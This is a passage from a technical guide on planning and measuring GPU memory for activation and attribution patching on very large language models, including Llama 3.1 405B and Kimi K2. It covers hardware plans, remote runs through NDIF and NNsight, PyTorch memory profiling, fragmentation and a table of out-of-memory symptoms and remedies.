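1. Fix the question, the score and the sites. A question about layers needs the residual stream, while a question about heads needs their outputs. The longest prompt in the dataset matters too, because it sets the peak.
2. Decide whether the experiment needs gradients. Patching each of Llama's 126 layers at one position takes 126 forward passes, or 50 seconds on eight H200s, so there is no reason to estimate. Patching every layer at every position would take 29 hours, so gradients are then worth the memory.
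3. Add up the ledger: weights, KV cache, captures, saved tensors, retained gradients and workspace. Leaving a tenth of each GPU free covers most of the workspace and fragmentation.
4. Choose the precision, the split and the recomputation. Dropping the tokens after the scored position or starting the graph at a later layer costs nothing if the question allows it. Checkpointing costs time. Compressing a BF16 model changes the model under study, so it should come last. For the split, a pipeline is easiest to hook, and tensor parallelism is worth the extra checks for thousands of prompts.
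5. Test the script on a few layers and a short prompt.
6. Measure the peak on every GPU.
7. Extrapolate to all the layers and the longest prompt.
8. Run the experiment, starting with the longest prompt. If memory runs out, it then does so in the first minutes instead of after several hours.

### Testing on a few layers

A researcher can check hooks before loading any weights. NNsight's scan mode uses fake tensors, which have shapes but no contents, so a patch at a neuron that doesn't exist fails immediately.

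Measuring memory requires real tensors. A copy of Llama with the full width but only four layers takes 34 GB in BF16 (6.4 GB for each layer plus 8.4 GB for the other weights), which fits on one 80 GB GPU. The weights can be random, because a dense model's memory use doesn't depend on their values. An MoE model needs its trained weights, because the router's weights affect how many tokens each expert gets.

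Running the script with four layers and again with two gives the cost of one layer:

memory per layer = (peak with 4 layers − peak with 2 layers) / 2

With frozen weights, the calculated memory use is 6.84 GB at 1,024 tokens and 7.31 GB at 2,048. The difference is 455 kB per token, the size of a layer's saved tensors. If the measured value is near 520 kB, the norms are probably saving FP32 copies or the attention code is copying the key-value heads. A third run at 4,096 tokens shows whether memory grows in proportion to length. If it grows faster, the software is probably storing the attention proportions.

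To extrapolate, the researcher multiplies the memory used per layer by the number of layers on each GPU, then adds the memory for the input or output matrix and the captures. A run of the full model on 100 tokens then tests things like loading, the split across GPUs and communication between them, which the small copy can't test.

Ready-made estimators may leave out some of the memory a run needs. *Messing around with fine-tuning LLMs, part 5* (2024) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. A DeepSpeed function estimated 17.68 GiB per GPU, but the run needed more than 40 GiB. The function counts parameters, gradients and optimizer state but not activations.

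### Three plans for Llama 3.1 405B

The table assumes frozen weights, an even load and 10% of memory left free. The 4-bit and FP8 totals are 4 to 6 GB higher than they would be if all the weights were in those formats, because the input and output matrices stay in BF16.

| Hardware and format | Usable memory | Weights | Left over | Tokens without checkpointing | Tokens with every layer checkpointed |
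|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 80 GB, 4-bit | 288 GB | 234 GB | 54 GB | 900 | 11,700 |
| 8 × 80 GB, FP8 | 576 GB | 410 GB | 166 GB | 2,900 | 36,000 |
| 8 × 141 GB, BF16 | 1,015 GB | 812 GB | 204 GB | 3,500 | 44,000 |

The token limits include memory only for saved tensors. Attribution patching also stores the activation differences, which take 4.1 MB per token for the residual stream. On the H200s, this lowers the limits to about 3,300 and 23,000 tokens. The actual split lowers them further.

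#### Four 80 GB GPUs, 4-bit weights

The standard prompt fits in memory only with checkpointing. A pipeline split puts 31 layers on each of the first and last GPUs and 32 on each of the other two. The first and last GPUs still use the most memory, because each also holds a 4.2 GB matrix.

| First or last GPU, attribution patching | Memory |
|---|---|
| 31 layers in 4 bits and one BF16 matrix | 59.8 GB |
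| Stored layer inputs | 2.1 GB |
| Activation differences | 2.1 GB |
| Saved tensors of one layer | 0.9 GB |
| One layer's weights, expanded to BF16 | 6.4 GB |
| Total | 71.3 GB |

The limit is 72 GB, so this plan leaves almost no free memory beyond the reserve. A kernel that expands one matrix at a time lowers the total to 66.6 GB. Each pair of prompts takes about 13 seconds, including two forward passes, the recomputation and the backward pass. The scores come from the 4-bit model, so a few of them need to be checked against the original, perhaps through a remote service.

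#### Eight 80 GB GPUs, FP8 weights

With a pipeline split, a GPU with 16 layers holds 51.0 GB of weights, 14.9 GB of saved tensors and 1.1 GB of differences. Expanding one matrix at a time adds 1.7 GB, for a total of 68.7 GB. The standard prompt therefore fits without checkpointing, as long as the software doesn't keep the expanded matrices for the backward pass. If it does, checkpointing every layer makes the prompt fit, with a total of about 60 GB.

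Plain tensor parallelism doesn't fit without checkpointing, because the weights and saved tensors take 81 GB per GPU.

The size of the downloaded files is worth checking first, because an FP8 version that leaves the attention matrices in BF16 takes 72 GB more (126 × 570 million bytes) than one that stores them in FP8, or 9 GB more per GPU. With that version, the run needs checkpointing in any case.

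#### Eight 141 GB GPUs, BF16 weights

This is the best of the three plans for gradients because it needs no quantized kernels and uses the model as Meta released it. For one standard prompt, attribution patching with a pipeline split takes 118 GB on the fullest GPU, which is under the 127 GB limit.

For longer prompts, the split matters as much as checkpointing does.

| Split | Tokens without checkpointing | Tokens with every layer checkpointed |
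|---|---|---|
| Tensor with sequence parallelism | 3,500 | 44,000 |
| Pipeline | 3,400 | 25,000 |
| Tensor | 1,800 | 6,000 |

Only sequence parallelism reaches the even-load figure of 44,000. In a pipeline, the GPU recomputing a layer has to hold all of that layer's saved tensors itself. In plain tensor parallelism, every GPU stores all 126 layer inputs.

The pipeline's figure of 25,000 tokens is also optimistic. At that length, the temporary gradients inside one feed-forward block take up to 25,000 × 4 × 53,248 × 2 bytes = 10.7 GB, and each GPU has only 14 GB in reserve. Planning for 20,000 tokens is safer.

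### Kimi K2 on eight H200s

Kimi K2 Thinking takes 594 GB in its native 4-bit format, which leaves 421 GB. CoreWeave's *Specifications and availability for the H200 (InfiniBand) GPU instance* recommends this kind of server for "full precision" models, including Kimi K2.6. For K2.6, "full precision" must mean the 4-bit release, since a BF16 copy takes about 2 TB.

The saved tensors for the standard prompt take 28 GB, or 56 GB if the MoE software also saves the experts' gathered inputs and outputs. Either amount fits easily. The expanded weights are the larger risk because all the experts in one layer take 34 GB in BF16.

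A pipeline split puts eight layers on each of five GPUs and seven on each of the other three. Eight layers take about 79 GB. If the software expands a whole layer at once, checkpointing every layer keeps only one expanded copy in memory, for a total of about 114 GB per GPU. Without checkpointing, ordinary automatic differentiation would keep all eight expanded layers, which take 271 GB, and the run would fail during the forward pass.

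Attribution patching takes about four seconds per pair by calculation, of which three go to expanding weights.

### Models above 1.5 trillion parameters

Kimi K3's weights take 1,561 GB. NVIDIA lists 2,100 GB of memory for eight B300s, which is 236 GB per GPU after subtracting the reserve. Splitting the weights evenly puts 195 GB on each GPU and leaves 41 GB free.

A pipeline split causes trouble here. All 896 routed experts in one K3 layer take

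896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 2 bytes = 59 GB

when expanded to BF16, which is more than any GPU has free. With expert parallelism, each GPU expands only its own 112 experts, which takes 7.4 GB. The software also has to divide the attention weights. Copying all 72 GB of them to every GPU, as servers often do, would raise the weights to 258 GB per GPU.

With every layer checkpointed, the stored inputs and the activation differences take 2.8 GB each. The feed-forward activation function takes up to 2.4 GB more for the layer in progress. The total is about 211 GB per GPU, not counting the tensors that K3's linear attention saves. The memory those take depends on the kernel, so the test on a few layers has to measure it.

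Other models of this size need several servers. According to Hyperstack's *Deploy Qwen3.8 Max on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.4T Inference* (2026), the FP8 files of that model take 2.50 TB. At 127 GB per H200, the weights alone need 20 GPUs, which in practice means three eight-GPU servers. Those servers leave about 545 GB for everything else. Two eight-GPU B300 servers leave about 1,280 GB, and the pipeline needs only one slow connection between them.

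Compressing Qwen3.8 Max to 4.5 bits per weight would reduce it to about 1,350 GB, which fits on one B300 server. For a first look at this model, though, a forward-only run on the FP8 files is probably the better use of the hardware, because it avoids the extra rounding and having to find a backward kernel.

### One GPU with a large CPU memory

On a server with at least 1 TB of CPU memory, a single 80 GB GPU can run Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 by streaming the weights from that memory, as MegaTrain does.

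For a batch of four prompt pairs, the GPU holds two layer buffers (12.8 GB), the output matrix (4.2 GB) and the checkpointed activations (37.5 GB), which total 54.5 GB of the usable 72 GB. The activation differences would take another 34 GB, which doesn't fit, so they go to CPU memory. Moving them adds only 4% to the traffic, because each layer has 0.27 GB of differences and 6.4 GB of weights.

Running both prompts in a pair through each layer while its weights are on the GPU avoids a third transfer of all 812 GB. A batch of four pairs then takes about 53 seconds on PCIe Gen5, so 100 pairs take about 22 minutes, assuming that copying and computing overlap completely.

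### When shared remote access is the better choice

NDIF, the shared service that runs NNsight experiments, suits researchers who don't have an eight-GPU server and need a few hundred runs with small results on a model it hosts. Running the model locally is better when an experiment needs very large captures, unusual kernels or a model that NDIF doesn't host.

The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits it to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. NNsight itself is open to everyone. *eDIF* (2025) reports on a European pilot of a compatible service. Users rated the pilot well, but switching between models remained a problem.

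#### How a remote run works

The researcher writes the experiment in NNsight and adds `remote=True`. The local copy of the model has no weights and takes no GPU memory. NNsight sends the experiment to NDIF, where it waits in the model's queue. When the experiment runs, the researcher's code can read or change each activation as the forward pass reaches it. Printed output comes back as log messages, which helps with debugging.

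Several users share one copy of the model. To keep their experiments apart, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues block direct access to the weights and allow only operations on an approved list. This affects methods that multiply activations by a slice of a weight matrix. In many cases the script can call the module instead. For example, it can call the final norm and the output matrix on an early layer's residual stream to find which tokens score highest.

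In tests on models with up to 66 billion parameters, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that remote execution added roughly the same delay to each request regardless of model size. Activation patching ran faster remotely than on their own server for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The remote service also saves users from waiting for the weights to load.

#### Hosted models

In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Presumably, hot models are ready to use and warm ones have to load first. NDIF had one server with eight H200s and six servers with four smaller A40 GPUs each. The H200 server can't hold both warm models at once, because Llama 3.1 405B takes 812 GB in BF16 and DeepSeek R1 takes about 671 GB in FP8.

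None of the trillion-parameter models was on that list. The selection changes, and `nnsight.ndif_status()` shows what is available.

#### Gradients

Sources disagree on whether gradients currently work remotely. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, says they don't. But NDIF added a section on remote gradients to NNsight's technical documentation in January 2026, and an example in *NDIF resilient ecosystem* runs a backward pass on a hosted model. The third-party guide may describe an older version, since its syntax differs from that in NNsight's own guide. Comparing one remote gradient from Llama 3.1 8B with a local one would show whether remote gradients work.

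In NNsight's current syntax, the script sets `requires_grad` on an activation, then reads its gradient inside a `with loss.backward():` block. Only gradients are available inside that block, so the script has to read any activations it needs before the block.

Memory may limit an experiment more than software does. With NDIF's tensor-parallel split of the 405B model over eight H200s, a backward pass over the standard prompt takes 131 GB of each GPU's 141 GB, even if the server holds no other model. Users share a model already in memory, so they can't change its precision or split. Short prompts and a graph that starts at a late layer are therefore the safest choices.

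#### Saved data

The server sends back only the values that the script marks with `.save()`, over the internet. At 60 MB/s, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, downloading the 8.5 GB residual stream of one standard prompt takes more than two minutes. A logit difference takes up a few bytes, so the script should compute its scores on the server.

NNsight can bundle several runs into a session, which waits in the queue only once. Later runs can use activations from earlier ones without downloading them. A patching experiment can therefore keep the clean activations on the server and return one number per patch.

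Tensors should be detached and moved to the CPU before they are saved. A list that collects them has to be created and saved inside the remote block. If it is created outside, it stays empty because the code that fills it runs on another machine.

### Measuring memory

PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse instead of returning it to the GPU driver. TU Berlin's *Memory Management on GPU* explains that this saves time, since a new request to the driver can take 1 to 10 milliseconds, while reusing a block takes microseconds. The two figures to watch are therefore allocated memory, which current tensors occupy, and reserved memory, which also includes the free blocks PyTorch has kept.

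This code prints both for each GPU, along with the peak:

```python
gpus = range(torch.cuda.device_count())
for i in gpus:
    torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats(i)

run_experiment()

for i in gpus:
    print(i,
          torch.cuda.memory_allocated(i) / 1e9,
          torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated(i) / 1e9,
          torch.cuda.memory_reserved(i) / 1e9)
```

If the split uses one process per GPU, each process has to print its own figures.

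Memory readings taken before and after a run miss the peak in between. In *Messing around with fine-tuning LLMs, part 5*, a small model had 4.60 GiB allocated after every training step, but PyTorch had reserved 12.47 GiB. Most of the extra reserved memory had held activations and other temporary tensors during the step.

The `nvidia-smi` command usually shows more memory in use than PyTorch has reserved, because it includes memory that PyTorch doesn't manage, such as the buffers of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. If the difference is large, communication buffers or another process may be using the extra memory.

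#### Memory snapshots

A memory snapshot shows which line of code allocated each block. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) describes recording one by calling `torch.cuda.memory._record_memory_history()`, running the code, and saving the result with `torch.cuda.memory._dump_snapshot("snapshot.pickle")`. PyTorch's interactive viewer displays the file. Snapshots leave out memory that NCCL allocates.

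For Llama's standard prompt without checkpointing, memory should rise by 0.93 GB per layer in the forward pass and fall again in the backward pass. With every layer checkpointed, it should rise by only 0.07 GB per layer in the forward pass, then peak briefly for each layer in the backward pass. If memory keeps rising during the backward pass, the script is almost certainly storing parameter gradients.

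#### Reading an out-of-memory error

PyTorch's error message gives the size of the request that failed, which often identifies the tensor. The message uses MiB and GiB. For Llama and the standard prompt, these are the most useful sizes:

| Failed request | Likely tensor |
|---|---|
| 64 MiB | residual stream at one layer |
| 208 MiB | one feed-forward vector for every token |
| 1,002 MiB | FP32 logits for every position |
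| 1,024 MiB | attention proportions of one layer |
| 1.63 GiB | a feed-forward matrix in BF16: a parameter gradient or an expanded weight |
| 3.91 GiB | parameter gradient of the output matrix |

A small request, such as one for 64 MiB, can fail because something else has filled the GPU. A memory snapshot is then more informative than the failed request.

### Fragmentation

PyTorch gets memory from the driver in segments and splits them into blocks. PyTorch's *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?* (2026) gives the example of a 32 MiB segment split into two 16 MiB blocks. When the script frees one block while the other is in use, the two can't merge, so the free half can't serve a 32 MiB request. In a large run, such gaps can add up to several gigabytes.

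The signs of memory fragmentation are an out-of-memory error while reserved memory is far above allocated memory, and a rising `num_alloc_retries` in `torch.cuda.memory_stats()`. According to PyTorch's documentation, this counter records how many times a memory request to the driver failed and PyTorch emptied its cache and tried again.

Setting `PYTORCH_CUDA_ALLOC_CONF=expandable_segments:True` before the script starts is usually the first thing to try. It lets PyTorch extend a segment instead of requesting separate ones of fixed size. The `max_split_size_mb` option stops PyTorch from splitting large blocks, though it can slow the run. Prompts of equal length also help, because each run can then reuse the previous run's blocks.

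Hooks can cause fragmentation. A small captured tensor that stays on the GPU can prevent `torch.cuda.empty_cache()` from releasing the large segment that contains it. Moving captures to the CPU after each prompt avoids this.

Background copies have a similar effect because each CUDA stream, a separate queue of GPU work, has its own cache of memory blocks (*A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator*, 2022). The main stream can't use memory that an offloading stream has freed until PyTorch runs low on memory and empties all the caches.

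### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory grows with each prompt | stored activations or scores still attached to the graph | store `x.detach().cpu()` and `score.item()`; use `torch.no_grad()` in forward-only runs |
| Failure at the first backward step | trainable weights, so PyTorch stores parameter gradients | call `model.requires_grad_(False)` before the forward pass |
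| One full GPU among idle ones | captures or logits collected on one GPU, too many layers there, or uneven expert routing | leave captures where they arise or move them to the CPU; select the scored position before the output matrix; assign layers by hand |
| Failure only on long prompts | stored attention proportions, or saved tensors that outgrow the free memory | use fused attention where no hook needs the proportions; checkpoint every layer |
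| Failure although much reserved memory is free | fragmentation | use expandable segments; keep prompt lengths equal |
| Weights take three or four times the size of the files | the loader expanded a quantized checkpoint | use a loader and kernels that support the format |
| A quantized model loads, then fails in a forward pass with gradients | automatic differentiation keeps the expanded weights | use a backward function that expands them again, or checkpoint every layer |
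| `.grad` is `None` | no graph, a detached tensor, or a hook that stored the recomputed copy | set `requires_grad` on an early activation; call `retain_grad()`; keep the first copy |
| Gradients are zero or too small | a position that can't affect the score, a kernel without a backward version, or a missing exchange between GPUs | test one layer against a known gradient; compare one GPU with two |
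| No error, but the run is very slow | `device_map="auto"` placed layers in CPU memory | print the device of each layer; add GPUs or reduce the precision |
| Error about tensors on different devices | a patch or steering vector on the wrong GPU | move it to the activation's device inside the hook |

The problem in the first row can end a run quickly. Suppose a forward-only script leaves gradients on and appends each prompt's score to a list. If the weights are trainable, each score keeps its whole computation graph in memory, which takes 162 GB for Llama's standard prompt. Eight H200s have 316 GB left after loading the weights, so the second prompt fails. Printing allocated memory after each prompt reveals the leak even on a small model, where the leak is too small to cause a crash.

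When a single prompt runs through a pipeline, usually only one GPU is busy at a time, so low utilization is normal and doesn't show that memory is unevenly divided. Memory balance depends on whether the GPUs have similar peak memory use.

When `.grad` is `None`, the quickest check is to print `score.requires_grad`. If it is `False`, autograd never started a graph or something cut every path to `score`, and printing `requires_grad` for each layer's output shows where. If it is `True`, the graph exists, but the script may be reading `.grad` from the wrong tensor.

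Some zero gradients are correct, such as those for tokens after the scored position. At the output of the last layer, only the scored position has a nonzero gradient, because no attention follows. If a gradient is zero anywhere else, the researcher can perturb that activation slightly in FP32, preferably on a smaller model, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the backward pass is missing a path.
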